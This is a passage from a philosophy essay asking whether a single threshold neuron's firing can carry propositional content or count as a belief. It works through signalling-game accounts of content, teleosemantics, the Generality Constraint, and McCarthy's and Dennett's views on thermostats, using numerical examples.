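log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)].

An entry is +1 if the signal doubles the state's probability, −1 if it halves it, and 0 if it makes no difference. At θ = 3, the prey unit's firing raises the probability of a fly from 10% to 67%, which gives log₂ 6.67, or about +2.7 bits. It lowers the probability of no fly from 90% to 33%, which gives about −1.4 bits. The other entries follow the same way.

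| Signal | Entry for "fly" | Entry for "no fly" |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at θ = 3 | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| Silence at θ = 3 | −3.1 | +0.1 |
| Firing at θ = 2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Silence at θ = 2 | −6.0 | +0.1 |
| Firing of a unit that never errs | +3.3 | −∞ |

Skyrms treats propositional content as a special case of this measure. A signal has propositional content only if it reduces the probability of at least one state to zero, which makes the logarithm for that state minus infinity. The signal's content is then that one of the remaining states obtains. If a monkey gives a certain call for eagles and leopards and for nothing else, the call means that there is an eagle or a leopard.

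If a unit never erred, its firing would therefore mean that there is a fly. At either threshold, the prey unit can fire whether or not there is a fly, so its firing means only "fly or no fly", which is always true. On this test, a noisy unit carries information but has no informative propositional content.

The result depends on which states one lists. If one lists states of the detectors rather than of the pond, an idealized unit's firing does have propositional content, just as it met Dretske's strict definition.

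The receiver also plays no part in the measure. Cutting the nerve from the prey unit to the tongue would leave every entry in the table unchanged. In *Signals that make a difference*, Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020) argue more generally that how Skyrms talks about signalling networks is in tension with his formal measure of information.

### Birch's nearest equilibrium

In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proved that Skyrms's definition makes false signals impossible. He argues that a false signal would have to exclude the actual state. But Skyrms equates probabilities with frequencies, so a signal excludes a state only if the sender never sends it in that state. A false signal would therefore have to occur in a state in which it never occurs.

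One fix is to say that a signal excludes a state if it lowers the state's probability to a small value, such as 1%. Birch rejects this fix because of Dretske's points about conjunctions and chains of signals.

He proposes instead that a signal's content is the information it *would* carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, in which the sender sends a different signal in each state.

Birch illustrates the idea with the Sir Philip Sidney game. The sender is either needy or healthy and can ask for water, and a donor decides whether to give it. With certain payoffs, needy senders always ask, healthy ones sometimes do, and donors respond to only some requests. A request then excludes neither state, so by Skyrms's definition it has no informative propositional content. But a small change in the payoffs would usually produce an equilibrium in which only the needy ask. On Birch's account, a request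 therefore means that the sender is needy, and a healthy sender's request is false. He prefers this to an account based on malfunction, because the healthy sender may be working properly and getting what it wants.

Changing the prey unit's weights cannot produce a separating equilibrium for "fly" and "no fly", because a pellet can activate the same detectors as a fly. Reaching that equilibrium would require better detectors or a pond cleared of everything else that sets the unit off. Either change could make firing coincide with flies, so firing at a pellet would be false on Birch's account.

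Whether a signal is false again depends on how one divides up the states. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. The call is false if leopards and cheetahs count as separate states, but it may be true if "large cat" is a single state. Birch calls this the partition problem and says he has no solution to it, though he mentions the option of treating two states as one if they always have the same payoffs. This would separate flies from pellets, since only flies feed the animal. But it would also separate plump flies from thin ones, and no prey unit has a different signal for each.

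### Content from payoffs

Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content. A signal's informational content is the set of probabilities of the states given the signal, so for the prey unit's firing at θ = 3 it is 67% for a fly and 33% for no fly. Its functional content depends on which states help to explain why the sender and receiver keep their rules. A signal has functional content only if some process of selection, such as evolution or learning, keeps the system at an equilibrium, and only if the receiver doesn't respond to every signal in the same way. The procedure for finding it is then:

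1. Find the baseline, which is each player's average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and does whatever then works best for it.
2. Find the states in which the signal occurs and the receiver's response to it gives both players more than their baselines.
3. Weight the gain in each of these states by the state's probability given the signal, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

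Suppose a caught fly is worth 4 units, a wasted snap −1, and staying still 0. Always snapping would average −0.5, so the best rule without signals is never to snap, which gives a baseline of 0. Snapping when the neuron fires beats this baseline only when there is a fly. The firing's functional content is therefore 1 for "fly" and 0 for "no fly", and the 45 of 135 firings that occur without a fly are false.

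Silence has no functional content in this example, because the receiver responds to it by staying still, which is worth 0 in both states and so never exceeds the baseline. That seems right for the prey unit, whose silence is just the absence of a signal. We don't have to suppose that the animal is constantly reporting that there are no flies.

Functional content can also cover several states to different degrees. Suppose that, of the 135 firings, 60 are for flies worth 4 units each, 30 are for edible beetles worth 2 units each, and 45 are for pellets. Flies provide 240 of the 300 units gained and beetles provide 60, so the content is 0.8 for "fly", 0.2 for "beetle" and 0 for "pellet". In words, the firing means that there is a fly or a beetle.

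The definition gives an odd result when there are more states than signals, as there always are for a single threshold unit. One of Shea and colleagues' examples has three equally probable states and two signals. The sender uses one signal for both state 1 and state 2, and the receiver's response to it has a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The baseline is 4, and only the payoff in state 1 exceeds it, so the signal means that state 1 obtains. The signal is false half the time it is sent, although the players are using the best rules available and neither misleads the other. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, the signal would mean "state 1 or state 2" and would always be true. It is hard to believe that such a small change in payoff turns half of the signal's uses from false to true.

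Shea and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition has problems and may not be the best way to make the idea precise. But unlike Skyrms's measure, it takes the receiver into account. If the tongue snapped only when the unit was silent, firing would have the same informational content but would no longer have the functional content that there is a fly.

### Signals that report and command

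So far the firing has counted as a report about flies, but it also makes the tongue snap. Ruth Millikan argues that many simple signals both describe the world and direct behaviour. In 1995 she named them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance tells other bees where the nectar is and also sends them there. In her view, the dance is not a report with a command added to it. Pure reports and pure commands are more sophisticated, because a pure report needs a receiver that can combine it with a separate goal before acting.

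The prey unit's firing fits this description well. As a report, it means "there is food here now", and as a command, it means "snap now". Either can fail without the other: if the unit fires at a pellet, the report is false even though the tongue snaps, and if it fires at a fly while the tongue is stuck, the report is true but the command is not carried out.

Skyrms's measure also applies to acts. At θ = 3, the tongue snaps in 13.5% of all moments but every time the unit fires, so the entry for snapping is about +2.9 bits. If the tongue never fails, firing also rules out staying still. By Skyrms's test, then, the firing has informative propositional content about what the tongue will do but none about whether there is a fly.

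I don't think that connecting the unit to a single act makes its firing only a command. The snap is worth making only if there is food, so the receiver relies on a fact about the world even though it has no separate state for that fact. But the case for calling the firing a report is stronger if the receiver can use it in more than one way. Suppose a second unit fires when the animal is hungry, and the tongue snaps only if both units fire. The prey unit's firing then doesn't determine by itself what the animal will do. If it also made a well-fed animal remember where the prey was, the same report would guide two different acts.

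### Relays and firing pins

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that cells like the prey unit aren't representations. He calls them receptors, structures that some condition reliably activates and that then cause something to happen. Ramsey requires a theory to explain how something "actually serves as a representation in a cognitive system" (quoted in Artiga, *Liberal Representationalism*, 2016). He thinks theories of receptors describe only a causal intermediary, like a relay in a circuit.

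A gun's firing pin illustrates the difficulty. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin strikes the cartridge and the gun goes off. The pin responds reliably to the trigger, and the gunmaker put it there to do so. But it would be strange to say that the pin represents the pulling of the trigger, and saying so wouldn't help explain how the gun works. Ramsey thinks the same is true of receptors.

Signalling games don't answer this objection by themselves, because one can describe the gun as a signalling game too. The states are "trigger pulled" and "trigger not pulled", the signals are the two positions of the firing pin, and the receiver is the cartridge. One could calculate every entry in Skyrms's measure. A defender of the prey unit has to find a relevant difference between the unit and the pin.

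One candidate condition is that the signal's convention be arbitrary. Artiga suggests borrowing this condition from debates about the genetic code, where some biologists and philosophers hold that no chemical law determines which sequence goes with which amino acid. The prey unit seems to meet it, because a unit that fired constantly and fell silent for flies would work just as well with a receiver that snapped on silence. A firing pin does not meet it, because only the blow can set off the cartridge. But an engineer can make a relay open a circuit instead of closing it, and adjust the next stage to match. Arbitrariness therefore separates neurons from firing pins but not from relays, and McCulloch compared the neuron to a telegraph relay.

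Artiga also contrasts giving someone food with signalling that there is food. Food itself nourishes the person, whereas a signal helps only because of the food it signals. Likewise, a snap feeds the frog only if there is a fly, while a cartridge goes off when the pin strikes it, whether or not anyone pulled the trigger. This seems to distinguish the frog's case from the gun's, but the distinction depends on what one counts as the receiver and as success. If the receiver is the gun's owner and not the cartridge, the shot is useful only if someone meant to fire, and the pin begins to look more like a signal.

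Several critics share Burge's complaint that talk of representation adds nothing to the biological explanation. Artiga replies that this assumes the representational and biological explanations are independent. If being a representation is just having certain functions within a sender-receiver system, as teleosemantic theories hold, the two don't compete, just as explaining a gas's pressure by its temperature doesn't compete with explaining it by the motion of its molecules. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that a functional explanation rules out a representational one, but it doesn't show what we gain by adding the word "representation".

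Ramsey accepts that one can also describe genuine representations in purely causal terms, but he thinks the role that theorists assign to receptors is not representational. Artiga answers that what makes a role representational is exactly what is in dispute.

In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga uses a cricket neuron to try to show that content does explain something. Bats hunt crickets by echolocation, and about a quarter of the 60 to 70 receptors in the cricket's ear respond mainly to high frequencies, including ultrasound. These receptors excite an interneuron called AN2, whose firing makes the cricket steer away. A burst of ultrasound explains why AN2 fires at a particular moment. Adapting an idea of Dretske's, Artiga argues that AN2's past correlation with bats explains why its firing came to make the cricket steer away.

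Ramsey could reply that the gunmaker, too, installed the pin because its movement correlates with the trigger's. *Challenging Liberal Representationalism (2019)* is a reply to Artiga by one of the critics he answers. It distinguishes the claim that representation is superfluous from what it calls the real explanatory challenge, and argues that Artiga hasn't met that challenge.

### More demanding receivers

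In his 1989 book *Simple Minds*, Dan Lloyd looked for the simplest possible representations and proposed three conditions. A representation must depend on several channels of information together, those channels must trace back to a single source, and the representation must be able to cause another representation or some behaviour. It represents that shared source.

Lloyd's conditions exclude a firing pin and a relay with a single input because each has only one channel. The prey unit has three channels and controls the tongue. His conditions also make sense of an error from the first section, in which a small pebble, a dark rock and a waving pale reed together activate all three detectors. The unit fires as if the three channels had the same source, although each has a different one.

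However, the prey unit's detectors all get their input from the eye, so their channels, traced back, may first meet at the image on the retina and not at the fly. A unit that fired only when the animal both saw and heard a fly would fit Lloyd's conditions better, because its channels would meet outside the animal. This would be true even if it had the same weights and threshold as a unit fed entirely by the eye.

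Lloyd's conditions exclude cases that Artiga accepts. Argentine ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect certain chemicals. When experimenters put extracts from dead ants on living pupae, workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile. A state that responded to a single chemical cue would fail Lloyd's requirement of several channels. Artiga thinks the ant's state could still represent a dead nestmate, because other social insects use different cues for the same purpose and the shared content explains what their behaviour has in common. He would also count hormones that carry signals between organs as representations.

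Rosa Cao placed much heavier demands on the receiver in a 2012 article, *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain*. She argued that a receiver of genuinely semantic information must be able to use signals to obtain rewards from its environment and have some flexibility in how it responds to those signals. She concluded that signalling between single neurons is "only weakly semantic at best". Neurons may carry plenty of correlational information about the outside world, but in her view only a receiver at the level of the whole organism can make their activity represent that world.

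The prey unit's immediate receiver is the mechanism that drives the tongue. This mechanism lacks flexibility because it always does the same thing when the unit fires, and it doesn't eat the fly. The animal, which does, could qualify as a receiver if it could also learn to ignore the signal around pellets. The prey unit is also a receiver, since it responds to its detectors. Training its weights with a food sensor, as in the earlier example, would give it some flexibility, but the reward would still come from the animal's environment rather than the unit's own surroundings, which consist of other cells.

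I find Cao's demand for flexibility more convincing than her demand that the receiver itself obtain the reward. A guard dog that barks at burglars may protect a house without being rewarded, and the owner can still rely on the bark. But if the immediate receiver doesn't need to benefit, something else has to determine which of the many mechanisms affected by a signal counts as its receiver.

### One unit among five

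In most nervous systems, many cells contribute to an act. Suppose five prey units feed the tongue mechanism, which snaps when at least three of them fire. As before, each unit fires in 90% of moments with a fly and 5% of those without. Suppose also that the units' errors are independent. This would require the units to have different detectors, because a pellet that activated shared detectors would set off all five.

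| Signal | Probability of a fly, given the signal | Skyrms's entry for "fly" |
|---|---|---|
| A particular unit fires | 67% | +2.7 |
| At least three units fire | 99% | +3.3 |

Joining the circuit doesn't change what one unit's firing indicates about flies, but it greatly reduces the firing's effect on the tongue. If a unit fires when there is no fly, the tongue now snaps only about 1.4% of the time, because the other units usually outvote it. A single firing also no longer rules out staying still, so by Skyrms's test it has lost the propositional content about the act that it had when the unit alone controlled the tongue.

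Under Shea and colleagues' definition, one unit's firing can still have the content that there is a fly, if the tongue's response is treated as a mixture of snapping and staying still. But the receiver responds only to how many of the five units are active, so it is more natural to take that number as the signal. A unit's firing would then be part of a signal, much as one of Revere's lanterns was part of the signal for "by sea". Millikan's double reading changes in a similar way. One unit's firing no longer instructs the tongue mechanism to snap, though it may instruct it to snap if enough other units are also firing.

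For Artiga, each unit can still represent something on its own, since it has a function and a downstream mechanism uses its activity. On Cao's view, the five units together contribute to what the animal represents, and each contributes very little. The mechanism that combines the five fits Lloyd's conditions better than any single unit does, because it draws on more channels.

Adding units wouldn't satisfy Ramsey if they were only more relays. He does accept S-representations, his term for elements of an internal map or model that a system uses in place of the thing itself. Suppose a circuit's activity kept tracking a fly's likely position after the fly flew behind a leaf, and the animal used that activity to aim its tongue where the fly would come out. A unit in that circuit could stand for one of the fly's possible positions. It would have this role because of its place in the model, so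 a unit with the same weights and threshold would not have it in a circuit that only counted votes.

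## Whether a single all-or-none signal can have the content of a sentence

Suppose that Ramsey's doubts are mistaken and the prey unit's firing does represent something. It might still not represent a proposition. The word "fly" represents something too, but nobody can agree or disagree with it. The firing could mean just "fly", or "fly here now", or "that thing is a fly". At θ = 3, the readings come apart like this:

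| Reading | A fly sets off the unit | A pellet sets it off, with no fly about | A pellet sets it off beside a motionless fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fly" | Neither true nor false | Neither | Neither |
| "Fly here now" | True | False | True |
| "That thing is a fly" | True | False | False |

In the last column, the pellet causes the firing, but a fly happens to be in the right place too. Which reading fits depends on how the tongue works. If it sweeps up everything in the area, the snap feeds the animal as long as a fly is there, so "fly here now" fits. If it follows one object, the snap feeds the animal only if that object is a fly. But then the tongue needs information about that object from elsewhere, because the unit's pulse is the same for every object.

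It is hard to read an actual firing as meaning only "fly." The word "fire" is neither true nor false in a dictionary, but it is true or false when someone shouts it in a theatre. "Fly" may be all that the unit's firings have in common, but each firing occurs at some moment in a particular cell. Millikan (2014), in *The Language-Thought Partnership*, argues that truth conditions come first, and that we work out what the parts of a representation refer to by abstracting from those conditions. On her view, a theorist extracts *fly* from many firings that were already true or false.

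### Place and time

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, discusses the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food, a signal almost as simple as the prey unit's. She translates it as "here's food now", because it does its job only if there is food where and when the hen calls. She also translates it as a command to come and eat, so the call has two contents. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that if teleosemantics implies that all simple signals have both kinds of content, it implies that every representation does, which undermines one of the main reasons for the idea. Even if the call is not a command, its descriptive translation is a whole sentence, although the call contains no words.

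In the prey unit, the place can come from the receptive field, the region of the animal's view in which a stimulus can affect the cell. Suppose the animal has nine prey units whose receptive fields divide its view into a three-by-three grid, and each unit sends the tongue to its own square. Pulses in units 5 and 6 are identical, but a pulse in unit 5 helps the animal only if there is a fly in the middle square, and a pulse in unit 6 only if there is one in the square to the right. Likewise, a pulse at noon helps only if the fly is there at noon. The cell and the time of the pulse determine what would make it true, although no part of the pulse represents a square or a time.

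Millikan counts time and place as part of a signal's structure. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on her work, discusses her claim that a beaver's tail slap, which signals danger, is "articulate" because it happens at a time and a place. The time and place matter because a slap made an hour later or a mile upstream is useful only if there is danger then and there. The notes call the claim odd, and it does sound odd, since hiccups and greetings also happen at particular times and places. But a greeting can serve its function without any such match, and Millikan herself gives "Hello!" as an example of an expression that has a function but no truth condition.

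A signal also doesn't have to be about the place where it occurs. *It is raining somewhere* describes an example from the philosopher François Recanati in which rain has become very rare, and a bell in a monitoring room rings if any of the detectors spread all over the earth finds rain. When the bell rings and the weatherman on duty shouts "It is raining!", he means that it is raining somewhere. The bell works like a threshold unit with θ = 1. Similarly, if all nine squares fed a single prey unit, and its firing only made the animal more alert, that firing would mean that there is a fly somewhere in view.

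It is also unclear which time "now" refers to. Suppose a fly activates the detectors at step 10, the unit fires at step 11, and the tongue arrives at step 13. If the fly leaves at step 12, the firing is true if it means that there was a fly at step 10 and false if it means that there will be one at step 13. Dretske's theory supports the earlier time, because the firing depends on what the detectors picked up. Millikan's supports the later one, because past snaps succeeded only if the fly was still there when the tongue arrived. On both readings, the content is true or false, and the time of the firing determines which time it concerns.

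### Feature-placing sentences

Some English sentences are true or false without picking out an object and describing it. The philosopher P. F. Strawson called them feature-placing sentences, and Han gives the examples "it is raining here" and "there is snow there". In "Fido is brown", the subject singles out a particular dog and the predicate describes it, but the "it" in "it is raining here" doesn't single out anything. The sentence means that a feature, typically a general kind of stuff, is present at a place and time.

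Szekely explains that Strawson's features make something a member of a kind, but don't include the information needed to re-identify a particular member. This closely fits the prey unit. If one fly leaves the receptive field and another arrives, the unit fires again, just as it would if the first fly came back. Two flies in the field at once produce the same pulse as one.

"There is a fly here now" is therefore a slight overtranslation. Logicians usually take such a sentence to mean that some individual is a fly and is here, but feature-placing doesn't involve individuals in this way. Millikan's "food here now" is closer, because "food", like "snow", doesn't divide what it applies to into countable things.

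But "it is raining here" has parts, even though it lacks a subject, whereas the pulse has no parts. Someone who can say that sentence can also say "it is snowing here" by changing one word, and "it was raining there" by changing two. Strawson's examples show that something can be true without naming an object, but they don't show that something can be true without having parts.

Chalmers suggests that a single unit in an artificial network might correspond to a proposition such as "It is sunny", though he thinks it impossible for every proposition to have its own unit. His example happens to be a feature-placing sentence. For "Australia is hot", he expects that a network must somehow combine a representation of Australia with a representation of *hot*.

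### One bit and a set of situations

If a proposition is a set of possible situations, as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker held, a signal without parts can have a proposition as its content. It only needs a truth condition, which separates the situations in which it is true from the rest. One bit is enough for this, however elaborate the proposition. For example, two generals could agree that a lit beacon means the king is dead, his brother has fled and the bridge is down. The beacon's single bit limits how many different messages it can send, but each message can be as detailed as the generals choose.

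The view can't distinguish propositions that are true in exactly the same situations, but this matters less for the prey unit than for people. A person could believe "There is a fly here" while doubting "There is a fly here and 7 is a prime number". Nothing the prey unit or the tongue does could distinguish the two, so treating them as the same loses nothing.

The beacon also counts against the argument that a pulse can't express a proposition because propositions have parts and a pulse has none. The beacon's message is about a king, his brother and a bridge, but no part of the beacon corresponds to any of them. Grzankowski similarly holds that pictures have propositional content and differ from sentences in the vehicle that carries it.

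However, the generals could think about kings and bridges before they agreed on the signal. The prey unit's signal can't get its content from a concept *fly* that someone already has. Someone who thinks that propositions are structured can therefore accept the beacon example and still ask what in the animal corresponds to the parts of the proposition.

### The Generality Constraint and systematicity

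Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thinkers that bears on this question in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). *The Generality of Particular Thought* states his Generality Constraint in roughly this form:

Anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F, for some reasonable range of properties G and objects b.

Under the generality constraint, someone who can think that Fido is brown and that Rex is asleep can also think that Fido is asleep. Philosophers disagree about how strictly to take this. *The Generality of Particular Thought* defends only a weaker version, and Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, point out that philosophers have used the constraint for several purposes.

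Unit 5 fails on any reading. It can signal a fly in the middle square, but not a pebble there or a fly anywhere else. It can signal a fly at noon or at dawn, but only by firing at that time, so at noon it cannot signal that there was a fly at dawn.

The whole animal could signal every combination and still not meet Evans's standard. If it had nine more units, one for a predator in each square, it could signal a fly or a predator in any square, which covers all eighteen combinations. But in his view, thinking that Fido is brown and thinking that Rex is brown both draw on a single ability, knowing what it is for something to be brown. The eighteen units might have entirely separate connections, so that damage to one left the other seventeen working normally. The animal would then have eighteen separate abilities rather than abilities shared across combinations.

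The firing may have a truth condition even if the unit fails the constraint. Evans meant the constraint to apply to conceptual thought, and he held that perception has a kind of content that doesn't require concepts. A unit that fails the constraint could still misrepresent whether there is a fly in the middle square.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument in 1988, based on what minds are actually like. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and explained it by saying that the two thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements. They were arguing against the theory that the mind is a network of simple connected units. In such a network, one unit might stand for "A and B" and excite two others that stand for "A" and for "B". The sentence "A and B" contains the sentence "A", but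 the unit for "A and B" doesn't contain the unit for "A". If the connection between those two units were cut, the network could still infer "B" from "A and B", but not "A". The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that minds able to draw one of these inferences can also draw the other.

This argument counts against the prey unit only if the animal has systematic abilities that need explaining. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it implausible that only creatures with language have such abilities. But snapping at flies doesn't require systematic abilities, and a single unit with no parts can explain it.

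### Red squares and blue circles

The contribution of structure is easiest to see when two things are in view at once. Four units that respectively detect red, blue, square and circle anywhere in view will all fire for a red square and a blue circle. They will also all fire for a blue square and a red circle, so their signals don't determine which colour belongs to which shape. Another threshold unit that receives only these four signals can't distinguish the two scenes, because its weighted sum is the same for both, whatever its weights are. A network of any size would have the same problem if it received only these signals.

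One solution is to have a separate unit for each combination. For example, a red-square unit could fire when a detector for red and a detector for squares are both active in the same small patch of the view. This distinguishes the two scenes, but the number of units grows quickly:

| What the animal distinguishes | One unit per feature | One unit per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 colours and 2 shapes | 4 | 4 |
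| 10 colours and 10 shapes | 20 | 100 |
| The same, with 10 sizes | 30 | 1,000 |
| The same, with 10 directions of movement | 40 | 10,000 |

These figures are for a single patch, and every further patch needs its own set. The extra units also don't add structure. The pulse for "red square" shares no part with the pulse for "red circle", so nothing in the signals themselves indicates that both concern something red. An animal could lose the red-square unit and still register red circles and blue squares. To register green squares, it would need a new unit, whereas a person who knows the words "green" and "square" can combine them immediately.

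The honeybee's dance has more structure than this, but arguably less than a sentence. In the simplified version in Shea's (2013) *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, the distance to nectar is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, and the angle of the dance gives the nectar's direction relative to the sun. The rules also cover new dances, so six waggles would mean 50 metres even if no bee had ever waggled six times. Shea points out that the elements of the dance differ from words. The predicate "is tall" isn't true or false by itself, but three waggles mean that there is nectar 100 metres away, whatever the angle. He compares the dance, roughly, to a list of complete claims joined by "and".

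But a list of this kind, like the colour and shape units, leaves out which properties belong together. Suppose there is nectar 100 metres away straight towards the sun, and more nectar 300 metres away at 84 degrees from the sun. If a bee dances three waggles, meaning 100 metres, at 84 degrees, both items on the list are true, since there is nectar at that distance and there is nectar in that direction. Yet the dance sends the other bees to a place with no nectar. So it must mean that there is nectar at that distance *in that direction*. The distance and direction are joined because the bees use both in a single flight.

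If the prey unit's detectors for small, dark and moving all have the same small receptive field, they usually respond to the same object. Their shared location then partly serves the function of "that thing" in a sentence, which is to attribute all three features to one object. This fails when a small pebble and a dark moving leaf are in the field together, because the features then belong to two objects.

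Networks can also join features by timing, for example if the units for red and square fire together and those for blue and circle fire together a moment later. Chalmers describes probes that detect which concepts a language model has joined. In such cases the joining is a property of several units' activity, so no single firing could represent it.

### Silence

The prey unit's silence is in one respect better evidence than its firing. At θ = 3, the unit is silent in 865 of 1,000 moments, and a fly is present in 10 of these. If silence means that there is no fly and firing means that there is one, silence is true almost 99% of the time and firing only 67%.

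However, silence can be good evidence that something is false without being a denial of it. The unit is also silent when the animal is asleep or the cell is dead. If a friend promises to ring if her train is late, her silence means that the train is on time. Without the promise, her silence would not mean this, even if she usually rings when she is late.

A unit's silence can gain content from how the animal responds to it. By the procedure that Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao proposed, silence had no content when the animal responded by staying still. Suppose instead that the animal moves to a new spot whenever the unit is silent, while the unit's weights, threshold and firing stay the same. Moving is worth 1 if there was no fly at the old spot, and 0 if there was. As before, snapping is worth 4 with a fly and −1 without. Without signals, the animal would do best by always moving, which averages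 0.9. Moving on silence does better than that average only when there is no fly, so silence now means that there is no fly, and it is false in the 10 silent moments when there is one.

Even then, the unit's silence can mean at most "there is no fly here", not "that thing is not a fly", which is about a particular object. The unit is silent for both a pale pebble and an empty view, so its silence can't mean that an object of another kind is present. In *Philosophy of Lang/Semantics*, a review of Millikan's book *Varieties of Meaning*, Raiskums (2005) reports that Millikan links this second kind of negation to subjects and predicates. To judge that an object isn't brown, one must recognize that its being green, for example, excludes its being brown. The prey unit can signal only one property and has no subject to attribute it to.

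### Graded signals

Cells that fire faster for some stimuli than for others, like the fibres in the frog's eye, may seem to call for a probability in place of a truth value. Suppose the prey unit had no threshold and its output simply increased with the number of active detectors. Comparing the earlier figures for θ = 3 and θ = 2 shows what each level would indicate:

| Active detectors | Moments with a fly | Moments without | Share with a fly |
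|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Two | 9 | 225 | 4% |
| One or none | 1 | 630 | 0.2% |

A graded signal can still be simply true or false. Its strongest output might mean that all three features are present, which would be false if any were missing. If the output instead means that a fly is 67% likely, a single pellet doesn't make it false, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 67% chance of rain. The signal would be wrong if flies became so rare that they were present in only 15% of such cases, but that error would show up only over many signals.

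The animal's behaviour could support the probability reading. At the middle level, snapping is worthwhile only if a fly is worth more than 25 wasted snaps, but at the top level a fly need only be worth more than half a wasted snap. If the animal snapped at the middle level only when it was close to starving, it would be treating the signal roughly as a probability. There would be less reason to think so if it just snapped harder in response to stronger signals.

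An all-or-none unit doesn't represent a probability just by being unreliable. A forecaster who says "rain" and is right two times in three has not said that there is a 67% chance of rain. A probability is also always the probability of something, so a credence of 0.67 that there is a fly still involves the proposition that there is a fly. A graded signal might change how strongly the animal is committed to that proposition without replacing the proposition itself.

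### Disagreements about the unit and about the word

Two philosophers could agree about everything the prey unit does and still disagree about whether it represents a proposition, because they mean different things by "proposition". For a philosopher who follows Stalnaker, a truth condition is enough. If the word is reserved for what someone can think by combining concepts, the firing has a truth condition but not a proposition as its content. Chalmers avoids the problem by speaking of generalized propositional attitudes, which include map-like states whose contents aren't structured like sentences.

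Other disagreements would remain if everyone stopped using the word. Whether a firing is about one square or the whole view depends on where the tongue goes, and whether silence means anything depends on what the animal does while the unit is silent. Damaging single units would help to show whether the animal has one ability to recognize flies or nine. The structured view also predicts that if the animal has thoughts with parts and can represent a fly above a leaf, it can represent a leaf above a fly. No such prediction follows from saying that the prey unit's firing is true in some situations and false in others.

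## Whether a threshold unit can believe something

A state can have true-or-false content without being a belief, since one can also hope or suppose that there is a fly. Anyone who says that the prey unit believes there is a fly therefore has to explain what makes its firing a belief. Philosophers have mostly discussed whether such a simple device could have beliefs by arguing about thermostats, which closely resemble threshold units because they switch when one quantity passes a fixed value.

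### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defended the claim that thermostats have beliefs, partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He credits it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He credits it with no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on, and with none about its own beliefs.

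According to McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without them.

He does give a case in which they help a little. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither did, because the fault was a stuck valve, which kept a controller from shutting off the hot water when it "tried" to.

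To keep people from ascribing whatever they like, McCarthy assesses whole schemes of ascription. A scheme assigns a set of believed sentences to each state of the machine, and it is better the more nearly it meets conditions such as these:

- The machine believes the obvious consequences of its other beliefs.
- Its beliefs change reasonably, with new ones coming from old ones, from observation or from communication.
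- Its beliefs are consistent.
- It does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- The scheme contains no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour.

The last condition rules out beliefs in stones, since stones don't do anything that a belief would help explain. The thermostat meets the conditions fairly well. Its beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that suits its goal, though it does no reasoning. McCarthy adds that thermostats with different mechanisms can share the same three beliefs, so ascribing those beliefs provides information that a description of any one mechanism would leave out.

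Under one scheme, when the prey unit fires, it believes there is a fly, and its goal is to catch flies. Under another, it believes at least two detectors are active, and its goal is to make the tongue snap whenever they are. Both schemes are consistent and simple. When the unit fires at the small dark pebble, its belief is false under the first scheme and true under the second.

McCarthy doubts that such ties will be common for systems of practical interest. He compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where two unrelated solutions almost never fit the same text unless it is very short. But a unit with two states is comparable to about the shortest possible text, so his conditions may well settle what a person believes without settling what the prey unit believes.

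McCarthy doesn't require the machine to have the concepts we use to describe it. The thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language. This removes one obstacle to attributing a belief to the prey unit, whose pulse has no parts, but it also sets a much lower standard for belief than many philosophers want.

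### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and makes successful prediction the test of belief. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out the result from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its design is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial. The intentional stance has more steps:

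1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out in the same way what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this procedure predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense.

An obvious objection is that this would make everything a believer. One can predict the behaviour of a lectern by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance has to let us predict something we didn't know. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

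The prey unit does slightly better than the lectern. Suppose someone who can see the pond, but not the animal's detectors, has to predict whether the tongue will snap. On the earlier figures, this is how often each method would be right in 1,000 moments:

| Method of prediction | θ = 3 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It never snaps | 865 | 631 |
| It wants flies, and snaps whenever there is one | 945 | 729 |
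| Apply the unit's formula to its detectors | 1,000 | 1,000 |

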